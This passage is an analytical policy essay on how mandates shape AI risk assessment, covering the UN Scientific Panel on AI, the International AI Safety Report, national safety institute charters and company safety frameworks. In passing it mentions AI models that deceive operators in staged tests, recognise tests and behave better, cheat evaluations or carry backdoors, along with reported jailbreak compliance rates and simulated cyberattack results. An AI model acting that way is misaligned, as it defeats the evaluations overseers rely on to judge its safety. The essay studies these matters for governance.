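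A separate group of government experts deals with lethal autonomous weapons, and its mandate has caused a dispute over scope. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the group's talks in 2025. More than ten years after the talks began, a few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, still insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons because it appears in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to delete it, and some warned of a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues think such disagreements reflect the states' interests in how broad the group's work should be.

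Other forums can sometimes take up subjects that a mandate leaves out. The expert group concentrates on the law of armed conflict, so many states welcomed a separate meeting in New York in May 2025, where they could discuss the use of autonomous weapons in policing. *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the REAIM summits on military AI, includes loss of control and escalation among the risks. SIPRI researchers study the dangers that civilian AI poses to peace. The dual-use questions therefore receive some attention, but no international scientific body has a standing duty to answer them.

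### The rule against prescribing policy

Resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Like the military limit, the "non-prescriptive" requirement was added partway through the negotiations. The draft of 15 May called for a "policy-relevant" report, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The next draft, three weeks later, added "non-prescriptive", which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* described as a clarification.

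The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and describes its work in almost the same words. The main reason for such a rule is that experts have no special authority over values, which is also the main reason for letting ministers choose a review's goal. Under the rule, governments that disagree about what to do can still accept the same account of the evidence. It also gives scientists some protection against the charge of campaigning.

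A report can be very useful to policymakers without recommending anything. Suppose that the Panel compared three rules for releasing powerful AI models, and that research showed how many of every 100 serious faults each would catch before release:

- The developer tests its own model: 50 faults, with no delay.
- An outside laboratory tests it as well: 70 faults, with a delay of one month.
- A regulator must also approve the release: 90 faults, with a delay of six months.

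A non-prescriptive report could include all of these figures. It could also state that a government that wants to catch at least 80 of every 100 faults must require a regulator's approval, because the other two rules catch fewer. It could not say that governments should require approval, because that depends on how much delay is worth accepting for each extra fault caught. A minister who has the figures can make that judgement without the Panel's help.

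The IPCC has used conditional statements of this kind very effectively. In 2018 it reported that, in pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero around 2050. Governments had already named 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, so the finding worked almost like advice, even though the IPCC did not tell them to aim for that figure. Governments have not agreed on any comparable limit for the risks of AI. The UN Panel can still say what a given goal would require, but it has to guess which goals its readers care about.

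Two weeks before the Panel reported, the European Union's delegate asked in the *EU Statement* (2026) how the Panel's members would communicate a finding that clearly pointed to "a needed governance response" without overstepping their mandate.

The members applied the rule loosely. Some parts of the Panel's report fit it exactly, such as a table comparing proprietary, open-weight, open-source and openly developed models. The table rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for the rest, and the members do not tell governments which kind to prefer. Elsewhere they come close to giving advice. They write that "proactive investment is needed" to include more languages and cultures, and that dialogue between developers, governments and scientists needs more sustained processes, for which a platform at the United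 Nations is "one promising option".

Few governments at the United Nations would object to more investment or more dialogue, which may be why nobody minded the lapse. Slowing or halting development of the most capable systems would be more contentious. Neither the executive summary nor the chapter on governance compares that option with continuing, even though the members warn of possible "catastrophic outcomes". The output rule barred only recommendations, so it permitted the comparison. Perhaps the members found too little research to make it, or perhaps they thought that even listing the option would look like advocacy. If they were worried about appearing to advocate, the rule had a wider effect than its wording required.

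The rule applies to the report, not to what members say in public. A press release issued with the launch quoted both co-chairs (United Nations, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. The journalist Maria Ressa said that the risks of the present trajectory were "too high". António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urged leaders to act together "without delay". The public therefore heard a call to action from individuals, but nobody outside the Panel can tell how many of the other 38 members would have signed it.

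The UN Panel did not copy the IPCC's approval process, in which governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this process the IPCC's sharpest independence problem and say it is unclear whether the UN Panel faces anything similar. The United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel is fairly clear on the point: its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This gives members more freedom over wording than IPCC authors have, but it also means that no government has endorsed the text, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it more easily.

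Governments still have one indirect way to influence the Panel. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the terms of reference continue. Panel members who want it to survive have a reason to avoid annoying governments, much like the Norwegian academics who hoped for another appointment.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments backed a shared assessment of the science of AI safety. Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN Panel, was commissioned to lead it. Bruun and colleagues note that it is modelled on IPCC reports. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

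The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and excludes systems built for a single task. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is within its scope, but a tool that only reads chest scans is not, even if the tool harms more patients.

The two assessments therefore have different limits. The UN Panel may examine the scan reader, because hospitals are civilian, but not an army's use of a chatbot. The International AI Safety Report's limit to general-purpose AI does not in itself exclude that chatbot. Neither scope includes single-purpose military systems, such as software that only picks targets, which leaves them to the military forums and their summaries of governments' views.

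The 2026 edition narrowed the subject further by concentrating on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first full edition, a year earlier, had also covered privacy, copyright and the environment. The change did not follow from the original mandate, since the declaration governments signed at Bletchley mentioned bias and privacy as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. There is a good reason for the narrower focus, because policymakers have the least evidence about new risks and other bodies, including the UN Panel, can cover the rest. The drawback is that an old risk can get worse without ever counting as emerging.

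A commissioner can also neglect a report without changing its mandate. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025, the next after Seoul, moved the agenda away from the dangers of advanced AI and towards its benefits and wider social effects. According to Bruun and colleagues, the organisers did not invite Bengio to present the report's conclusions in the official programme, although he discussed the report at side events. Some participants took this as a sign that governments cared less about safety. Others welcomed the new agenda because it made room for subjects such as energy use and bias, which they thought earlier summits had neglected.

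### What the mandate caused and what the members chose

Critics of the UN Panel's first report have objected to its definition of AI, its priorities and its evidence. Some of these follow from resolution 79/325, and the panel's members decided the others.

| Feature of the July 2026 report | What the resolution says | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| No military AI | Activities limited to the non-military domain | Governments |
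| No chemical or biological misuse so far as it is military | Nothing specific | Members, interpreting the military limit |
| No tests of AI systems by the Panel itself | Assessments must analyse existing research | Governments |
| About four months from first meeting to publication | Report due at the Global Dialogue, set for Geneva in 2026 | Governments, mostly |
| Focus on general-purpose AI | No limit to any kind of civilian AI | Members |
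| Definition of AI | None | Members |
| Choice of the "most pressing" topics | No hazard list or ranking | Members |
| Little visible disagreement | Nothing on consensus | Members |

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) mainly criticises the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio, an AI researcher at Cambridge, compares this with a 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which a system worked towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped those words in 2023, and the Panel's definition does not mention objectives. He argues that policymakers who start from such a definition will ask what AI does rather than who designed it to do so, and that companies will escape responsibility as a result.

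Salvaggio attributes this partly to the mandate. In his view, a panel that had to be neutral and reach a consensus could not name the conflicts between the AI industry and the people it harms. But the resolution neither defines AI nor requires consensus, and the IPCC, which has a similar rule against prescribing policy, repeatedly reports that human activity causes global warming. Salvaggio mentions that precedent himself, but it weakens his explanation because it shows that such a rule doesn't stop scientists from saying who caused a problem.

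The Panel's report also names those responsible more often than his title implies. The Panel's members write that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". But a government that uses the report's opening description as a definition in a law may leave out the passage about firms.

Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, ask why the Panel emphasized the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk so heavily. They note that these emphases match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, and that the report doesn't explain how the Panel selected or ranked its topics. They object that readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the Panel judged it important or because of who its members were, though they do not doubt the members' integrity.

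The complaint about balance seems overstated. Only two of the eight headings in the Panel's main chapter of findings cover AI agents, which act with little supervision, and capabilities that are advancing faster than the means of measuring them. Four concern the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, its unequal benefits, and what poorer countries need in order to use or influence it. The complaint about method is much harder to answer. The Panel explains only that it chose "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and that it focuses on general-purpose systems because companies are deploying them at scale. The EU had asked in June whether AI in robots and factories would get equal attention, and the resolution would have allowed that.

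An open mandate makes this kind of explanation more important. When a government writes a hazard list, readers can see which dangers the experts had to cover. Here governments left the choice to 40 people, who did not publish their reasons. That freedom allowed the members to put possible loss of control over AI in front of every government. But readers have no written instruction to compare with the contents, so an omission might reflect a considered judgement, a lack of time or a lack of interest.

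Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel for smoothing over disagreement. Its members say the report represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point, but they do not record who disagreed about what. Elsewhere they describe their task as documenting both "consensus and disagreements". They set themselves this task, which is not in the resolution, so it is harder to blame governments for the missing dissent.

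The Panel's members and governments share responsibility for the evidence more evenly. The Panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, yet, as Tucker and colleagues point out, it relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The members could have explained how they allowed for this, but they could not have run their own tests instead, because governments confined them to existing research. The business lobby had asked for such a limit in its comments on the first draft, and the next draft contained one, though other delegations may have wanted it too.

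The restriction also means that the limits of one review can affect another. If companies don't test for a danger and earlier reviews leave it out, the UN Panel has less to summarise, however broad its own terms. Its members cite the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report on several points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The scope Bengio's team chose for that report can therefore affect the evidence available to the Panel.

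Members had four months to write the report, which probably explains some of the gaps. They first met on 3 March 2026 and had to publish before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. They called the result preliminary and plan a comprehensive report for 2027, with shorter briefs on single topics in the meantime. The EU suggested nine subjects for these briefs, including cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state actors. The Panel's examples so far include the environment and child safety, which were also on the EU's list, but neither cybersecurity nor malicious use by non-state actors. The Panel has said that its list is not exhaustive, and its mandate allows it to write about the two security topics.

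## Safety institute charters: which hazards and whose systems may be assessed

The UN Panel relies on others to test AI systems, and companies run most of those tests. The main public testers are the safety institutes, which governments have been setting up since November 2023. Each works under a charter, a standing mandate that sets its tasks for years rather than for one report. A gap in a charter can therefore affect every test the institute runs and every review that relies on those tests.

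### Ten charters compared

Most charters consist of a ministerial announcement and a list of tasks, and only some are backed by statute. The table covers nine early institutes and the one the Australian government announced in November 2025.

| Institute | Legal basis | Hazards named | Hazards excluded | Whose systems | Power to publish or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Bias and freedom of speech are not a focus | Advanced models from any country | Publishes; cannot block |
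| United States: CAISSI, formerly the AI Safety Institute | Commerce secretary's decision, 2025 | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | None by name | American models by agreement; adversaries' models | Publishes, but the White House can intervene; cannot block |
| European Union: AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, and the AI Act | Systemic risks to health, safety, security, rights and society | Military, defence and national security uses | General-purpose models on the EU market | Can test, fine, restrict and withdraw |
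| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | No fixed list; guidance covers disinformation, fairness, privacy and security | None by name | Mainly advises developers on testing their own | Publishes guidance; cannot block |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act since 2026 | Risks to life, body and property | AI used only for defence or national security | No nationality named | Publishes research; cannot block |
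| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Designation of a university centre, 2024 | No fixed list | None by name | No nationality named | Publishes research; cannot block |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government programme, 2024 | Risks of advanced AI in general | None by name | Mainly funds research | Publishes research; cannot block |
| France: INESIA | Government decision, 2025, joining four existing bodies | Risks to national security; unreliable models | None by name | No nationality named | Publishes research; cannot block |
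| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Government programme, 2025 | Bias, deepfakes, threats to privacy | None by name | Mainly funds tools suited to India | Publishes research; cannot block |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2025 | Emerging risks and harms in general | None by name | Advanced models | Advises regulators; cannot block |

Only the European Union's charter includes a power to keep a model off the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, fine its developer and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The other institutes need a developer's consent to test a closed model before its release or with its safeguards switched off, but they need no consent to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. Foreign open-weight models are therefore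 the easiest to test thoroughly and write about frankly.

None of the ten charters forbids research on a particular civilian hazard. Most of their limits are of the weaker kind, where a charter permits a conclusion but gives nobody the job of reaching it. Their priorities differ a lot, though. India's and Japan's institutes work on bias and fairness, which the British one has set aside, while the British and American ones concentrate on weapons and hacking.

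The word "safety" has also become less popular. In November 2024 the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, now lists the network's publications under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. A new name doesn't necessarily change anyone's research, and the two institutes that rewrote their charters in 2025 revised them in different ways.

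### Britain: a new name and much the same research

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The founding paper gave it four subjects to evaluate: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and harm to privacy), the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of human control. Under the same paper, the institute would not declare any system safe, because the available tests could not justify that verdict.

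In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The risks named in the announcement all involved people misusing AI to build chemical and biological weapons, attack computers, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

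He was largely right about research on loss of control. Two months later the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers without help. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It also kept some of its work on society, including experiments with nearly 77,000 participants that measured how far chatbots could shift people's political opinions.

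Political persuasion is much easier to present as a security problem than a model's tendency to underrate women's job applications, because a hostile state could use persuasion. Other public bodies can examine bias, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models. Nobody can count the bias studies the institute would otherwise have run, so the effect of this part of the change is unknown.

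The British case is good evidence that an institute with a security remit can still research loss of control. However, the announcement did not mention the subject, so the research depended on the people running the institute and on ministers who let them continue. A later minister could end it without changing the remit.

### The United States: new tasks as well as a new name

The American institute was already close to the security agencies under President Biden. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce with the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to manage the "emerging national security and public safety implications" of AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more".

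On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department gave the centre six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
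- Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition.
- Assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that arise from adversaries' systems.
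- Coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

This list omits public safety, and demonstrable risks have replaced the taskforce's "emerging" implications. The list no longer names nuclear security or critical infrastructure, although "such as" means they could still be included. The taskforce continued, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

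The clauses also treat American and foreign systems differently. The third task covers the capabilities of both, but the fourth, which includes "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", covers only adversaries' systems. An American model could also behave covertly against its users' interests because of faulty training or tampering. The centre could examine this under its general task of improving security, but its instructions don't specifically mention it.

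The sixth task gives the centre a stake in the results of its own tests. If it found a serious danger in an American model and published the evidence, European regulators could cite that evidence to justify stricter rules, which the centre's staff might then have to oppose. The staff could conclude that a foreign rule is necessary, since the text only requires them to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" ones, but that conclusion would be awkward for a body that acts as industry's main contact in the government.

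### The present name and legal status

By late October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that the old term implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

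Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) did not extend the centre's work to systems far more capable than any human. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean such systems, and many of the gravest worries about AI concern them. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SI means whatever American law already defined as AI. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are the six from 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI" and a few references to other parts of NIST reworded, and they still focus on demonstrable risks.

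The centre still appears to exist by the commerce secretary's decision rather than under a statute of its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June and without a named sponsor, would have established a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in law. The centre has since taken a different name, and NIST's page lists the tasks the secretary assigned rather than those in the bill.

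The draft is broader than the present charter. It would have the centre measure risks "including" those to national and economic security, and let the director assess any relevant AI system. It would not require the centre to oppose foreign regulation. It would also require an annual report on capabilities that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly" have in coming years, so the centre would have to consider capabilities it could not yet demonstrate.

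The centre's work would be less useful to readers outside the government. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to publish any information from that developer. No government body could use the information to regulate that developer's related activity. The centre would have no enforcement powers, and the law establishing it would expire after five years.

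### What "demonstrable" leaves out

The charter does not define "demonstrable". The word most naturally means that someone can use a present system to show a capability that would plausibly lead to the harm. For example, a tester can ask a model to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure and have experts check the answer, without anybody making a pathogen. "Demonstrable" can't mean that the harm has already happened, because the charter's examples include biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a government that waited for an attack would have no use for a test.

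The centre's recent work fits this reading. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. An uplift test can show a risk before any harm occurs.

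Loss of control is harder to demonstrate. A researcher can show that a model deceives its operator in a staged situation, but the harm people fear would come from a more capable model, possibly one that nobody has built yet, in a real setting. A sceptic can reply that the behaviour matters only in the laboratory. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the danger becomes harder to demonstrate even as it grows.

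Some risks, such as widespread dependence on a few AI companies or a race that leads them all to shorten their tests, could do great damage even if every system passed its own evaluation. Requiring dangers to be demonstrable can also be circular, because nobody can demonstrate a danger until a test for it exists, and an institute that focuses on demonstrable dangers has little reason to develop that test.

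In a hypothetical case, testers can demonstrate that a model raises the chance of a £1 billion cyberattack by ten percentage points, an expected loss of £100 million. They also suspect that there is a 1% chance that the model's successor will escape its operators' control and cause £50 billion of damage, an expected loss of £500 million. The charter directs them to the first risk, even though the expected loss from the second is five times as large.

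The argument for "demonstrable" is that nobody can check the 1%. An equally sincere expert might put it at one in a million, which would reduce the expected loss to £50,000. A government that acted on such guesses could restrict useful products for no good reason, whereas other laboratories can repeat a demonstration and find its mistakes. This is a strong argument against basing rules on speculation, but a weaker one against investigating, because research lets people demonstrate or dismiss a vague suspicion. The EU's AI Act takes the wider approach, since its definition of systemic risk includes effects that are "reasonably foreseeable".

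The charter's instruction to "focus on" demonstrable risks does not forbid other work, and the centre's staff have done some. NIST's page links to a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which has little to do with weapons. Another recent publication covers preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

### What the American centre has published

Since June 2025, the centre has published more evaluations of Chinese models than of American ones, as one would expect if the wording of its charter affects its output.

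| Model | When | What the centre measured | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models, with security shortcomings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Performance, censorship, adoption | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
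| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Performance, cyber skills, security, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber skills, jointly with Britain | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. The list contains no comparable report since June 2025 that is mainly about an American model.

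The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was the most openly competitive. It reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

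CAISI also tested for political censorship, which has no obvious connection with cyberattacks or weapons. It compared Kimi K2 Thinking's answers with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The test makes sense only because the centre's instructions include "malign foreign influence". The American action plan of July 2025 had also required the centre to publish such evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate.

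The charter seems to have had much less effect on the findings. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes several results that favour the Chinese model. None of the publicly available attacks the centre tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it attempted all ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. This report contains no censorship test. The staff seem to have honestly answered the question they were given, as in the persuasion model.

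The institutes' independence is valuable. Z.ai placed its model between two recent Claude models in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude on a private test that could not have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar gap. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 90% on a public science test, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

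The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report needs more care. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses on its own service. The centre disclosed this and warned that results on that service might differ. The choice is defensible because a criminal can download the model too, but the comparison does not show how safely each company runs its product.

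### Where the American models appear

In these reports, the centre uses American models as the standard for measuring Chinese ones. One test in the GLM-5.2 report gave models known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scored how far they got in exploiting them. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Mythos Preview was the more dangerous model on this test, but the report treats its score as evidence of an American lead. A report on Mythos Preview would have had to consider whether the model's safeguards were adequate for its abilities.

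The former institute did publish reports on American models, releasing joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart in late 2024. This before-and-after comparison suggests that the charter affects what the centre publishes, but other causes are possible. Companies share unreleased models under agreements that protect commercial secrets, and the White House has had its own views on what the centre should publish.

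In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still evaluate models internally, so the pause limited what it could publish more than what it could conclude. The GLM-5.2 report came out the following month, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models.

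Another good reason to publish more on open-weight models, whatever their nationality, is that their developers cannot recall them and users can strip out their safeguards. The British institute, UK AISI, whose charter does not mention adversaries, ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It said it chose them because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in this field. The American centre might therefore have tested many of the same models under a neutral charter. A neutral charter is less likely to have led it to measure their agreement with the Communist Party.

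### Joint tests by the American and British institutes

The joint tests of 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development for both models. The last field matters because a model that is good at AI research could help build its own successors, a danger that is not clearly a weapons or hacking risk. The institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, shortly before its developer planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyberattacks. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of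 ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The institutes gave a practical explanation for the change from several fields to one, though it looks like the effect of two security charters. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the developer hosted Kimi K3. They also published just a week after the model's release. One hurried assessment can't show that joint work has narrowed permanently. Because this one covered only cyber tests, it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 could help someone make a pathogen.

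### Does a narrow security remit protect an institute?

Defenders of narrow remits argue that a broad one would achieve less. Companies let security specialists test unreleased models because the questions are technical and the specialists can keep secrets. Legislators from any party will fund work to prevent terrorist attacks, but a body that studies bias or misinformation makes enemies. On this view, an institute that gives up the divisive subjects keeps the access and funding it needs to study the most dangerous ones.

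In the United States, CAISI's narrower remit may have helped it extend its access to AI systems, but it was not a condition of access. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing ones to reflect its new instructions. It tested Mythos Preview with some of the developer's safeguards switched off, which no outsider could have done. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to work with the institute under Biden, when its remit was wider.

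The evidence on funding is weaker. The House draft would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Canada's institute has a general safety remit, and the Canadian government announced C$50 million for it in 2024, before it opened.

The argument from political survival is stronger. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, so the institute might well have closed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributed the survival of the institute's "core mission" to bipartisan support. After the reported pause, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again. He praised its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*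 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The centre's emphasis on adversaries had evidently won it an ally whom a report on bias might not have attracted.

A security remit also gives security agencies a claim to the work. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes, and recommended independent assessors from federally funded research centres. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September,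 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The centre survived, but its focus on security did not earn it the leading role in security testing, and it gained no power over releases. When the government wanted Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026, the White House issued the directive, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An institute with a broader remit might have fared worse under the same administration, but there is no way to check.

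Defenders of the security label have a better example in the British institute, because it gave up one subject publicly and continued to study loss of control. It could also fill part of the American gap, since many of the models it tests are American. But no British law requires their developers to hand over unreleased models, so the arrangement lasts only while they agree to it.

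## Company safety frameworks: hazard lists, thresholds and comparisons

Safety institutes test only some models. For most other tests, governments and the public depend on evaluators whom the developers employ or hire. These evaluators work under a company safety framework, a published policy that lists the severe risks the developer will assess and how it will respond when a model reaches a set level of capability or risk, called a threshold. The company therefore writes the mandate for its own evaluators, and it makes money if they conclude that a model is safe to sell.

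OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a typical procedure. Staff work out how a capability could lead to severe harm and set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Before a release, they run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate decides.

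The group's rules also mildly limit what it can recommend. After reviewing the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. It should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group can therefore easily conclude that a model isn't ready for release, but its listed options don't include abandoning the model permanently.

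### The current versions

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between late February and the end of May 2026, and a fifth, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's framework is a year older, but the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is useful for comparison because OpenAI drew on it.

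| Developer | Version | Main hazards with thresholds | Notable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, AI-accelerated research | Dropped an earlier pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Merged the last two into one domain |
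| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Removed persuasion |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Published criteria that OpenAI partly adopted |

The lists overlap heavily on weapons and hacking but differ most on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects how each decides what belongs on its list.

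### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it decides which capabilities to track. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of its criteria. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of harms that each criterion could exclude.

| Criterion | What it requires | A harm it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Damage from behaviour that nobody has foreseen |
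| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Officials gradually ceasing to question an AI system's advice |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A wave of fraud that costs $20 billion |
| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Propaganda that governments could already produce as cheaply |
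| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right | Doctors losing a skill over ten years that retraining could restore |

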